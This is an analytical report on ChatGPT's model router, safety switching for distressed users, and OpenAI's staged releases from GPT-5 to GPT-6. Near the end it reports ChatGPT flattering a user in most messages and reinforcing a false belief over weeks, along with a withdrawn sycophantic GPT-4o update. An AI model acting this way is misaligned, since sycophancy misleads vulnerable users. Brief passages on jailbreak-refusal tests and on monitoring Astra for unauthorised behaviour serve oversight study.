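To assess the October update to GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI estimated how often responses in real traffic fell short of its guidelines, had clinicians compare the new model's responses with GPT-4o's, and ran an automated grader on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each topic.

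| Topic | Fewer poor responses in real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fewer undesired responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The automated scores deserve the least weight, even though they look the most impressive. The addendum to the system card explains that OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August model therefore scored low partly because of how the cases were chosen, and almost any different model might have done better on them.

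The clinicians' judgements are better evidence, because psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses themselves. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Two people who each labelled half the responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were about halfway between chance and complete agreement. A difference of 39–52% still means something, but the size of the improvement depends on which clinicians OpenAI asked. The clinicians also belonged to a network that advised the company, and some of its members had helped write the ideal responses.

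The estimates from real traffic don't rely on deliberately difficult test cases, but they do depend on OpenAI's ability to find the relevant conversations, which it described as difficult, and on its own definition of a good response. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributed the 65% reduction to both the new model and additional safeguards, but did not separate their effects.

The addendum shows that GPT-5 Instant improved a great deal, but it offers less support for OpenAI's claim that the model had caught up with GPT-5 Thinking. It gives no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so readers can't check whether moving these conversations away from the reasoning model made the responses worse.

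### Whether the routing reduced harm

None of these results compares messages that the router moved with similar messages that it left alone. The clinicians' review comes closest, because it compared GPT-4o with the updated GPT-5 Instant, the model that would answer a GPT-4o user's distressed message after 3 October. If the clinicians' judgements hold in ordinary use, switching models reduced the chance of an undesirable reply by 40% to 50%. That is a good argument for moving the message, even against the user's wishes.

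Better replies may not lead to less harm, though. OpenAI's October figures cover only what ChatGPT wrote, not whether people hurt themselves, sought help or became more deeply deluded. The switch itself could also have done some harm. Someone attached to GPT-4o might feel rebuffed if ChatGPT's manner changed just after they confided something painful, and might then stop confiding or move to a less careful chatbot.

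The outside evidence from Lex and the forum users supports the claims that the detector reacted to harmless messages and that people resented being moved, but it did not follow anyone in a crisis to see what happened next. OpenAI could learn more by leaving a random half of borderline messages with the model the user had chosen and comparing how the two groups of users fared over the following weeks. This would be hard to justify for people in clear danger, so even a well-run experiment would leave the most serious cases uncertain. Publishing the detector's error rates would be easier, and would let outsiders judge how many people OpenAI was inconveniencing for each person it might be helping.

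### What safety switching covers in 2026

Routing one message at a time can miss signs of danger that build up over several conversations. For example, a question that seems innocent on its own may call for more caution if the same person talked about suicide the day before. In May 2026, OpenAI described a partial remedy called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

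Distress is the only trigger for safety switching that OpenAI has explained in any detail. When OpenAI withdrew automatic switching for harder questions from Plus and Pro on 14 September 2026, it added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", but did not define those purposes. The October version of OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* repeated this without specifying what triggers a switch or which model receives the conversation. OpenAI also warned on the page that some higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests might face refusals or additional checks, but did not say whether those checks could change the model.

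By November, OpenAI had removed the sentence about safety switching from the help page, along with the rest of a paragraph about model switching on the Plus and Pro plans. It was probably just shortening the page, since it announced no policy change there. But subscribers who used the page to choose a model would no longer learn from it that ChatGPT might override their choice.

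## How manual choice returned and automatic switching was withdrawn

Plus subscribers lost access to all their older models when GPT-5 reached their accounts in August 2025. Their model picker then had two entries, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, and OpenAI described the result as "a single auto-switching system". The company had not warned them that it would remove the older models, though on the same day it gave 30 days' notice that it would retire an older voice mode.

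### The return of GPT-4o

Some people protested that their work had been disrupted. *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users*, a post on a small personal blog, collected the titles of several complaints, including one about "no warning, broken memory, lower limits". Others missed GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI later acknowledged feedback that the first version of GPT-5 had seemed too reserved and professional. Improving the router could not have satisfied these users, because GPT-4o was no longer among the models it chose from.

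Within days, OpenAI relented and let Plus subscribers get GPT-4o back by turning on "Show legacy models" in their settings. The blogger thought the restored model's answers still resembled GPT-5's, and asked the model about this. It replied that OpenAI could have modified its behaviour, but a chatbot can't inspect its own workings, so the reply isn't evidence either way.

On 12 August, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to the picker for all paying users and divided GPT-5 into three modes. Auto let the router decide, Fast gave quick answers, and Thinking used the reasoning model. Altman predicted that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Subscribers could also turn on other models, including o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of GPT-5 Thinking. With those turned on, a Plus subscriber had at least eight options,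 as many as in the old picker.

The Decoder concluded that complexity can only be shifted, and that users have to make up for a router that works poorly. This is a little harsh, because people who ignored the new menu still got automatic switching, whereas those who ignored the old one had always got GPT-4o.

Free users did not get GPT-4o back, but on 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5's tone warmer for everyone, with small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI reported that in its internal tests, the new personality was no more sycophantic than the previous one.

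In September, OpenAI gave subscribers control over how long GPT-5 Thinking worked, because some had complained about the wait. Plus and Business users could choose Standard or Extended, and Pro users could also choose Light or Heavy. Plus subscribers had been getting Extended, but OpenAI made the quicker Standard setting the default. Those who didn't change the setting therefore got less reasoning than before, even when they had selected the reasoning model themselves.

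### The end of automatic switching on Free and Go

On 11 December 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI removed automatic switching from the Free and Go plans. It announced this at the end of its notes on GPT-5.2, a new series of models. Free users would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu in the message box. OpenAI wrote that the change was "to maximize choice".

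This explanation is weak. Free users could already select the reasoning model by hand, so the change only removed an option. Those who never wanted to wait were now assured of a quick answer, but OpenAI could have given them that by making automatic switching optional, as it had for subscribers.

WIRED noticed the change and reported two other explanations, which The Decoder summarised. An unnamed source familiar with the situation said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, people on Free and Go preferred the standard chat experience. It added that it might restore the router for free users once the technology improved. Plus and Pro subscribers would keep the router.

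The Decoder also pointed out that sending more messages to expensive models cost OpenAI money. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argued that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users never checking which model they had. Neither outlet attributed the point about cost to anyone at OpenAI. Gizmodo had asked the company for more details but had received no answer when it published.

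The claim about delay has the best support, even though it comes from one anonymous person. OpenAI's release notes also suggest that users disliked waiting. Besides the September change, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times on 10 January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, and it cut Standard slightly again on 3 February. It had also shortened the Extended setting by mistake in January, which it reversed on 4 February. By December 2025, ChatGPT also had an "Answer now" button that stopped the model's reasoning and produced an immediate response.

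All of this concerns people who were using a reasoning model, many by choice. Free users whom the router had switched to one automatically had even less reason to expect a wait. But OpenAI published no figures on daily use with and without the router, so nobody outside the company can check whether daily use fell.

The anonymous source and OpenAI may have been describing the same finding. Suppose OpenAI compared free users with and without the router, and those with it came back less often. That result could be described as a fall in daily users or as a preference for standard chat. Either way, it wouldn't show that people were better off without reasoning, because someone who doesn't notice a wrong answer may still return the next day.

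Cost is also a plausible motive. If free users got 30 million answers a day from the reasoning model, and each answer used 2,000 more tokens than a quick one, the extra output would have cost $600,000 a day, or about $220 million a year, at the price OpenAI charged developers. Both usage figures are guesses, and OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower than its prices. Even so, the expense would have been large for a service with no subscription revenue, and Altman had expected the use of reasoning to grow.

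On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans in the United States. This gave it another reason to care about daily use, because an app with advertising earns more when people open it more often. SemiAnalysis had expected the router to help OpenAI make money from free users, but OpenAI had removed the router for those users two months before the advertising tests began.

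Free users once again had to ask for reasoning, which few of them had done before GPT-5. OpenAI has not published how many do so now. In March 2026, OpenAI also began using GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, to answer Free and Go users who selected Thinking.

### How the picker changed in 2026

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, but OpenAI gradually made it less visible. The table shows the main changes on Plus.

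| From | Main choices on Plus | Automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking | Built into GPT-5 |
| 12 August 2025 | Auto, Fast, Thinking | One of the three modes |
| 17 March 2026 | Instant, Thinking | A setting under "Configure", already on for people whose last chat used Auto |
| 10 June 2026 | Instant, Medium, High | A choice in the general settings |
| 14 September 2026 | Instant, Medium, High | Retired |

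In June, OpenAI replaced the names of models with levels of effort. Standard thinking became Medium and Extended became High, while Pro subscribers also had Extra High and two Pro options. These names are easier to follow than "o4-mini-high". In the same month, OpenAI let paying users hold down the send button on their phones to choose a model for a single message, a choice the router had previously made for them.

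OpenAI removed automatic switching from Plus and Pro on 14 September without giving a reason. It told subscribers they could still use the picker to give ChatGPT more time, and it kept automatic switching for safety. Free users had already lost the router, and OpenAI had not restored it to them, though it had said in December that it might.

Users' dislike of waiting explains this second withdrawal less well than the first, because subscribers had been able to avoid automatic switching since August 2025, while free users had less control. Perhaps few subscribers still used automatic switching once it became a setting, but OpenAI didn't publish that number either.

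Business customers still have a form of automatic switching. In November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* described a setting called "Higher intelligence", which controls whether ChatGPT adds reasoning when someone has selected Instant. OpenAI warned that this may use up the customer's reasoning allowance. In August 2025, automatic switches had not counted towards subscribers' weekly limit on reasoning. OpenAI can now limit the cost of reasoning that nobody requested, at least for these customers.

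### Unlimited chat and the Think button

In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, the default for Free and Go users. A week later, OpenAI began giving these users unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, and a Think button for harder questions. Altman had promised unlimited chats in his February 2025 roadmap, but by the time OpenAI delivered them, it had stopped deciding automatically when free users needed more reasoning.

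According to OpenAI, free users who press the Think button still get the small model Luna, while subscribers get the larger GPT-5.6 Sol or its successor. The button makes Luna spend longer on the question. That may well be enough for a scheduling puzzle, but some questions need knowledge or skill that a small model lacks however long it works.

On 7 October, OpenAI began introducing GPT-6 to ChatGPT's paying users and announced that Free and Go users would start getting GPT-6 Luna the next day. At the end of the month, its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for the Free and Go plans. Either the new model had not yet reached everyone or OpenAI had not updated the page.

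OpenAI also became slower to remove old models. It gave users 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement, announced in January 2026, and 90 days' notice of o3's. By June, it generally kept a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor.

Users complained even when they had notice of a model's retirement. In November, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users called the coming loss of that model "painful" and considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. By then, Plus and Pro no longer had automatic switching for hard questions, so it can't have caused these complaints. Much of the anger in August 2025 may likewise have been about losing a familiar model, in which case it would have followed even if the router had worked perfectly.

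### Reasoning inside one model

OpenAI had planned from the start to combine GPT-5's separate models into one. It moved closer to that on 12 November 2025 with GPT-5.1 Instant, a fast model that could use what OpenAI called "light adaptive reasoning" on tougher questions. GPT-5.1 Thinking also became better at matching its thinking time to a task's difficulty. Auto mode continued to choose between the two.

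With adaptive reasoning, part of the decision about how much to reason comes after the model has started on the problem. Unlike the router, the model can check its progress and then either answer or continue. The user also stays with the same model, which avoids a sudden change in style when a question gets harder.

The rule for when reasoning is worth its cost can be applied to each step separately. The model should take another step if

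v × (qₙ₊₁ − qₙ) > c + w × t

As before, v is the value of a good answer and w is the penalty for each second of waiting. The chance of a good answer after n steps is qₙ, and one more step costs c and takes time t.

Suppose a good answer is worth 20 cents and each reasoning step costs two cents, including the wait. The chance of a good answer is 60% with no reasoning, 80% after one step, 88% after two and 90% after three. The first step adds 20 percentage points, worth four cents, so the model should take it for a net gain of two cents. The second adds only eight points, worth 1.6 cents, and the third adds even less, so the model should answer after the first step.

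Suppose a router must choose between no reasoning and all three steps. The three steps add 30 points, worth six cents, but also cost six cents, so neither choice yields a net gain. Most of the benefit came from a small amount of reasoning, which the router could not choose.

OpenAI has not disclosed how its models decide when to stop. A model would normally learn when to stop during training, without calculating anything like this formula. Following the formula can also make a model stop too early. If the first two steps of a mathematical proof achieve nothing and the third completes it, a model that judges each step separately will not start.

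A model may also be confident in a wrong answer from the start and stop reasoning too soon. This is the same mistake as a router leaving a hard question with the fast model, but it's even harder for users to detect. With a router, they could at least find out which model had answered. When one model handles everything, its name doesn't show how much reasoning went into a reply.

GPT-6 can also reduce the wait by starting its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, then adding more findings without another prompt. Someone comparing two phone contracts could read the monthly prices while GPT-6 works out the total cost over two years.

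This addresses the delay that WIRED's source blamed for the fall in daily use, but later reasoning may contradict what the user has already read. OpenAI described how the model adds to an answer but not how it corrects an early mistake. People who read only the first few lines will get little benefit from the reasoning that follows.

### Did routing fail, or did newer models absorb it?

The slogan "thinking built in", which Fortune (2025) quoted from GPT-5's launch, fits GPT-6 better than GPT-5. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol powered every level from Instant to Extra High for subscribers in October 2026, and only the Pro option used another model, GPT-6 Astra. On the free plan, Luna handled both ordinary questions and those sent with the Think button.

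Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for this. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune that the idea of combining several models dates from around 2018, and that GPT-4 might have used a router without anyone outside OpenAI knowing. A model with a single name in 2026 could also use a router without outsiders knowing.

OpenAI originally promised to merge its models and to have the system decide when to think. Even if it has merged the models, it has kept only part of that promise, because most people with individual plans now have to decide when the model should think. The model may still adjust its reasoning within the level they choose.

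The timing somewhat supports the idea that adaptive reasoning made the router unnecessary. OpenAI removed automatic switching from Free and Go a month after releasing GPT-5.1 Instant, and from Plus and Pro three weeks before bringing GPT-6 to ChatGPT. But OpenAI did not give this reason either time, and it still offers automatic reasoning to Business customers, who would gain nothing from it if Instant already reasoned as much as each question required.

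OpenAI still sorts individual users' messages automatically to make some answers faster, although it has withdrawn the automatic switching that made answers slower. In April 2026 it introduced "Fast answers", which gives an especially quick reply to common factual questions when ChatGPT has "a high-confidence answer ready". Users can turn this feature off. OpenAI didn't disclose whether a different model writes these replies, but the system has to decide which questions qualify.

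OpenAI appears to have withdrawn the router from the free plan more for commercial than technical reasons. It was paying for reasoning that free users had not requested, and many of them apparently disliked waiting for it. Cost may also help explain why Business customers kept automatic reasoning, since their allowance limits how much they can use. This explanation fits Pro subscribers less well, because they lost automatic reasoning despite paying at least $100 a month.

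None of this shows whether the router was good at recognising hard questions. OpenAI could have withdrawn an accurate router because reasoning was slow and expensive, or an inaccurate one because it made people wait for no benefit. Anyone thinking of building another router would draw very different lessons from these two cases, and only OpenAI has the data to tell which one happened.

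## Whether the launch ended staged access to reasoning models

Free users first got access to a reasoning model, o3-mini, 141 days after OpenAI released its first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini. In August 2025, GPT-5 reached free users and subscribers over about the same two days. In timing, staged access to reasoning models had ended for almost everyone with an account, but OpenAI still restricted access in several other ways.

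### Five forms of staged access

OpenAI also stages access by model strength, in addition to date, plan, quantity and permission. It gives people different versions of the same release, such as a smaller one or one that works for longer. These five forms overlap because a person's plan usually determines how much they can use a model and which version they get, but they limit different things. For example, someone with only ten messages to a strong model can get help with a dangerous question that a weak model may never answer usefully, even with unlimited messages.

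| Form | Reasoning models before GPT-5 | GPT-5 in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Subscribers got o1-preview 141 days before free users got o3-mini | Free, Plus, Pro and Team users got it between 7 and 9 August |
| Plan | Only paying users got o3 | Every plan could reach the main reasoning model |
| Quantity | Weekly limits on o1-preview, even for subscribers | Tight limits on Free, looser ones on Plus, none on Pro |
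| Model strength | o4-mini for free users, o3 for subscribers, o3-pro for the most expensive plans | The same two main models for everyone, GPT-5 pro for Pro and Team, and smaller fallback models |
| Permission | A subscription was enough | An account was enough |

With GPT-5, OpenAI nearly stopped staggering release dates for consumers. Only Enterprise and Edu customers and people without accounts had to wait longer, so some of OpenAI's largest customers got GPT-5 after users with free accounts.

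Usage limits accounted for much of the remaining restriction on access to reasoning. OpenAI could also ration reasoning without users seeing it, by setting the router to use it less often while leaving the published limits unchanged.

Strictly speaking, access is staged only if the restrictions eventually end, and some of OpenAI's did not. In November 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-5 pro with GPT-5.1 Pro, again for Pro users, without ever having extended GPT-5 pro to Free or Plus users. GPT-5 pro is better described as a more expensive product than as the first stage of a wider release.

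### Releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2

The August arrangement lasted only one release, as OpenAI went back to serving paying users first with GPT-5.1 three months later. The table follows OpenAI's release notes, except for the last row, which comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

| Release | Who got it first | What free users got |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Free, Plus, Pro and Team | The same two main models, within about two days |
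| GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | Pro, Plus, Go and Business | The new models after paying users, on no stated date |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Paying users | GPT-5.2 Instant by default, with reasoning only by choice |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, 5 March 2026 | Paying users | GPT-5.4 mini from 18 March, through the "Thinking" option |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May 2026 | Everyone | The same model, from the same day |
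| GPT-5.6 update in chat, 6 August 2026 | Plus and Pro, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the same week |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | A limited set of organisations, then paid plans | Nothing announced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September 2026 | Pro, then Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu | Nothing announced |
| GPT-6 in chat, 7 October 2026 | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, with GPT-6 Sol | The smaller GPT-6 Luna, from 8 October |
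| GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October 2026 | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu | Nothing announced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November 2026 | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu | Nothing announced |

Two entries need some interpretation. On launch day, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI hits back at Google's Gemini 3 with new advanced model* reported that GPT-5.2 was going to paying users, while OpenAI was already describing GPT-5.2 Instant as the new default for free users. Free users most likely got it soon afterwards, as with GPT-5.1. OpenAI didn't name any plans when it announced GPT-5.4 Thinking, but two weeks later it made GPT-5.4 mini the reasoning model for Free and Go users and the fallback for everyone else once they had used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance.

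The release of GPT-5.5 Instant most resembles the August 2025 launch because everyone got the same model on the same day, but it was a fast model. The last full-sized reasoning model OpenAI announced for every plan was GPT-5.2 at the latest. Free users had access to one for about seven months at most, from 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.4 mini became the model behind their "Thinking" option on 18 March 2026. For the last three of those months, they had to request it.

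Access also got worse for subscribers to Go, the low-cost plan. In November 2025 OpenAI included them among the paying users who got GPT-5.1 first. By October 2026 it was giving them a later release date and a smaller model, as it did free users.

From the summer of 2026, OpenAI also released many of its strongest models outside ordinary chat. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and both GPT-6.2 models went to Codex, its programming tool, and to ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks such as preparing a presentation from a company's files. Work is not available to Free or Go users on the web or on phones. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the Mac and Windows versions were available on all tiers, so some free users may have been able to use GPT-5.6 there in July, a month before it reached them in chat.

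### The limited first release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case since GPT-5 of OpenAI restricting a model for safety. On 7 August 2026, a year after GPT-5's launch, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in the upcoming model. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

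OpenAI slowed the release of Astra and notified the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. By then the company had spent several weeks strengthening its safeguards. In tests that used known tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The delay applied to everybody, so it wasn't staged access.

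OpenAI began a staged release of Astra on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identified them as members of the Daybreak Access programme. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users "over the coming days". By 9 September, it listed Astra among the models that could answer harder questions in ChatGPT's voice mode, so the first stage probably lasted less than a week.

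A week or less is enough to catch a fault that appears constantly, or to find out whether the monitors interrupt too much legitimate work. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) gave a different reason for starting with businesses, which was to let them address vulnerabilities in their own systems. A company might manage to scan its most important code in a few days, but fixing what it finds, testing the fixes and getting customers to install them usually takes longer.

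OpenAI's restriction on advanced hacking work probably protected people more. The subscriber version of Astra would review code for weaknesses and help patch them, but it would not write even a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw can be used in an attack. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for such work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The restriction didn't expire after a few days, and it targeted the dangerous ability itself, so people could still use Astra for other tasks, such as spreadsheets.

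OpenAI also made Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk, so a person could keep access to the model but get less help from it. In effect, OpenAI left part of the staging to its Enterprise customers. Astra was off for them until an administrator enabled it, and administrators could restrict which websites and applications it used. OpenAI recommended these restrictions as a way for teams to "start with a limited configuration and expand".

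OpenAI applied its High-capability safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning model and released it to all its consumer plans at once, and did the same with GPT-5.5 Instant. It released Astra, the first model at the Critical level, to selected organisations first. Staging access by capability level is sensible, but the evidence for this pattern includes only one Critical model, and that model was unusually expensive to run, which may also explain its limited release.

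### The case for a real break

The new default supports the view that August 2025 changed something important more strongly than the dates do. Free users had already been able to choose a reasoning model for months, but an option that hardly anyone selects works much like the small first stage of a staged release. It reaches only people curious enough to look for it, and their number grows slowly.

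The router removed that filter and gave free users a model about as capable as o3. No later release combined a single launch date, a single default, no opt-in and a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best at the time.

The opposing case is that OpenAI replaced one kind of staged access with others: usage limits, smaller fallback models and a stronger version for its most expensive plans. A free user who hit the limit during a long task still had worse access than a subscriber, even though both had "GPT-5".

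Both arguments are right about August 2025, but the later releases support the second. OpenAI withdrew the automatic switching that had made reasoning a default, then replaced the reasoning model on the free plan with a smaller one. Consumers' waiting time fell from months to about a day, but the difference between the free and paid models grew again. In August 2025 free users could send a few messages to the same main models as subscribers, and a year later they could send unlimited messages to a smaller model.

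Free users have not gone back to waiting months for any reasoning at all. Luna can reason when someone presses the Think button, and OpenAI updates it at about the same time as the models for subscribers. The launch therefore ended one kind of staged access, in which only subscribers had a reasoning model, but not the practice of giving the best reasoning models to a smaller group. Free users don't know whether they will get models such as Astra later or not at all. It-daily's *Gradual rollout* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had left open whether free users would ever get Astra.

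### Safety, revenue and scarce computing power

OpenAI has given safety reasons for requiring permission for access, and mostly capacity reasons for limiting usage. It restricted GPT-4.5 to Pro users "due to GPUs", and described GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for subscribers, as a way to keep reasoning available "during high usage". When Plus subscribers complained about their weekly limit on GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI raised it fifteenfold within five days of the launch and cited no new safety evidence. If the limit had been a safety measure, OpenAI would have needed a reason to think the increase was safe.

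Usage limits can still slow down someone who needs weeks of help with a biological weapon. But the protection is weak, because that person could pay for a subscription or open more accounts.

Staging access by plan brings in revenue most directly. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Pro 500, a $500 monthly subscription that was at first the only Pro plan with Ultrafast, a faster service for GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers paying $100 or $200 could not get Ultrafast even by buying extra credits. Faster service has no obvious connection with safety, and the cheaper plans already included the model itself. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that OpenAI widened access to Ultrafast in November.

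The motives are harder to separate when OpenAI restricts a model's strength. GPT-6 Astra launched at $50 per million output tokens for developers, five times the price of GPT-5 a year earlier. Cost alone could explain why free users didn't get it. GPT-6.2 Sol is more puzzling, because Rojas lists it at $10 per million output tokens, the same price as GPT-5 when OpenAI gave it to everyone.

Token price therefore doesn't fully explain why free users get Luna. Free users now have unlimited chats, which makes any extra cost per message harder to control, and Sol may write more tokens per task than GPT-5 did. OpenAI may also want to give people a reason to subscribe. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced Luna and the unlimited chats by citing OpenAI's mission to make artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. That is a good reason to expand free access, but it doesn't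 explain why subscribers get a stronger model.

Safety measures can use up computing power. OpenAI monitored all external use of Astra that involved tools, checking the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. The company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this came "with significant compute cost". If monitoring increases the computing power each task needs, a developer that insists on it can offer fewer free tasks. Outsiders could not then easily tell whether a limit on free use came from a safety rule or a shortage of chips.

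In some cases, a safety restriction can be identified by whether the developer can name the danger and say what evidence would let it relax the restriction. OpenAI came close to this with Astra, for which it published the Critical threshold, described its safeguards and explained which defenders would get more access. It gave no comparable account of why Pro users got GPT-6.1 Sol before Plus users, or why free users got GPT-6 a day after subscribers. Commercial priority would explain both delays. So would a wish to spread the load on its servers, which is reasonable given that OpenAI had struggled to finish the GPT-5 rollout on time.

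Governments can also affect the timing. Axios reported that the US administration had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and that Altman said the company made "many changes" after discussing it with officials. The report doesn't connect this delay with the order in which different plans got the model.

### What a one-day delay can teach

A developer can learn from an early group only if the group has the model long enough for a problem to appear and for someone to notice it. Suppose subscribers are d days ahead of free users, a harm takes h days of use to appear, and the developer needs another r days to recognise it. By then, free users have already had the model for

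h + r − d

days. If the result is negative, the warning comes before free users get the model.

If a form of emotional dependence took 30 days to develop and OpenAI needed another week to recognise it, the warning would come 37 days after the first users got access. With the one-day gap that OpenAI planned for GPT-6, free users would already have had the model for 36 days. With the 141-day gap between o1-preview and o3-mini, free users would not have got access for another 104 days.

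One day is too short to catch even some faults that appear quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update for sycophancy on 29 April. That June it withdrew a new version of o4-mini just under a week after deployment, when automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content. In both cases, giving some subscribers access a day early would not have protected anyone else. A day is long enough to discover that the servers are overloaded or that a component has failed completely, as the router did on GPT-5's first day.

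OpenAI does use longer stages for some features that handle sensitive information. In January 2026 it gave Health, a part of ChatGPT that can read medical records, to a small group of early users "to learn and continue refining the experience". It began opening Health to adults in the United States on 23 July, more than six months later, and credited feedback from the early testers. ChatGPT's personal finance feature went to Pro users in May, Plus users in June, and Free and Go users in October, 140 days after Pro users. OpenAI didn't say whether it chose that order to learn from early users or to increase revenue, but the interval was long enough to find problems that take weeks to develop.

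A longer delay would help less if subscribers and free users used different models. In October 2026 subscribers got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, so OpenAI would have learned mostly about Sol by watching subscribers for another month. Some problems would probably appear in both models, because both are part of GPT-6. But a smaller model can make mistakes that a larger one avoids, and free users may ask different questions or use ChatGPT more for company.

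The same problem can arise with hand-picked testers. According to Keverenge, people who tried GPT-6.2 before its release complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers. OpenAI thought some of them had missed its last-minute improvements, which would mean they had reviewed a version the public never used.

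## What exposing hundreds of millions at once does to harm and learning

Suppose a new model has a fault that appears once in a million messages, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a common medicine. If OpenAI gave the model to 10,000 people who each sent ten messages a day, one of them would encounter the fault about every ten days. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, so if everyone got the model, the fault would appear about 2,500 times a day. If the model answered only 1% of those messages, the fault would appear about 25 times a day.

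A developer usually needs several reports before it can tell a fault from a misunderstanding. Suppose users report one case in five and the developer needs ten reports, so the fault must occur 50 times before anyone recognises it. Suppose also that a fix takes three days, during which people keep using the model. The total number of cases is then

k/s + p × f × N × r

Here k is the number of reports needed, s is the share of cases that users report, and p is how often the fault occurs per message. N is the number of messages a day, f is the share of those messages that the new model answers, and r is the number of days a fix takes.

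| Release | Cases per day | Time to recognise the fault | Time until the fix | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot of 10,000 people | 0.1 | 500 days | 503 days | 50 |
| 1% of traffic | 25 | 2 days | 5 days | 125 |
| 10% of traffic | 250 | 5 hours | 3.2 days | 800 |
| Everyone | 2,500 | 29 minutes | 3 days | 7,550 |

The pilot would take five days to find a fault 100 times as common, but it would take 500 days to find this one, and no company will test a model for that long. Releasing the model to everyone reveals the fault in half an hour, but the fix still takes three days. Compared with a 1% release, a full release brings the fix forward by two days but causes 60 times as many cases, and nearly all the extra cases occur after the developer knows about the fault.

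Waiting also does harm, because the old model has faults of its own. OpenAI found that GPT-5's fast model gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o did. If one GPT-4o response in 100 had such an error, moving every message to the new model would prevent 11 million errors a day. Keeping 99% of messages on GPT-4o for five days would therefore allow about 54 million errors to prevent about 7,400 cases of the rare fault. The delay is worthwhile only if the rare fault is more than 7,000 times as bad as an ordinary factual error. A dangerous dose may well be that much worse than a wrong date, but a badly formatted table isn't. The developer also has to accept the delay at every release, including those that turn out to have no such fault.

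### Harms that a count of messages misses

The calculation assumes that the 1% resembles everyone else. A random sample of all users would include people who write in Swahili or who talk to ChatGPT mainly for company. A sample of Pro subscribers might include hardly any people from these two groups, and so miss faults that affect only those groups.

It also assumes that each case happens in a single message. Florida's complaint against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks over several weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern cryptography. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. A reviewer checking one message at a time could easily have passed them all, because many would have looked like ordinary encouragement.

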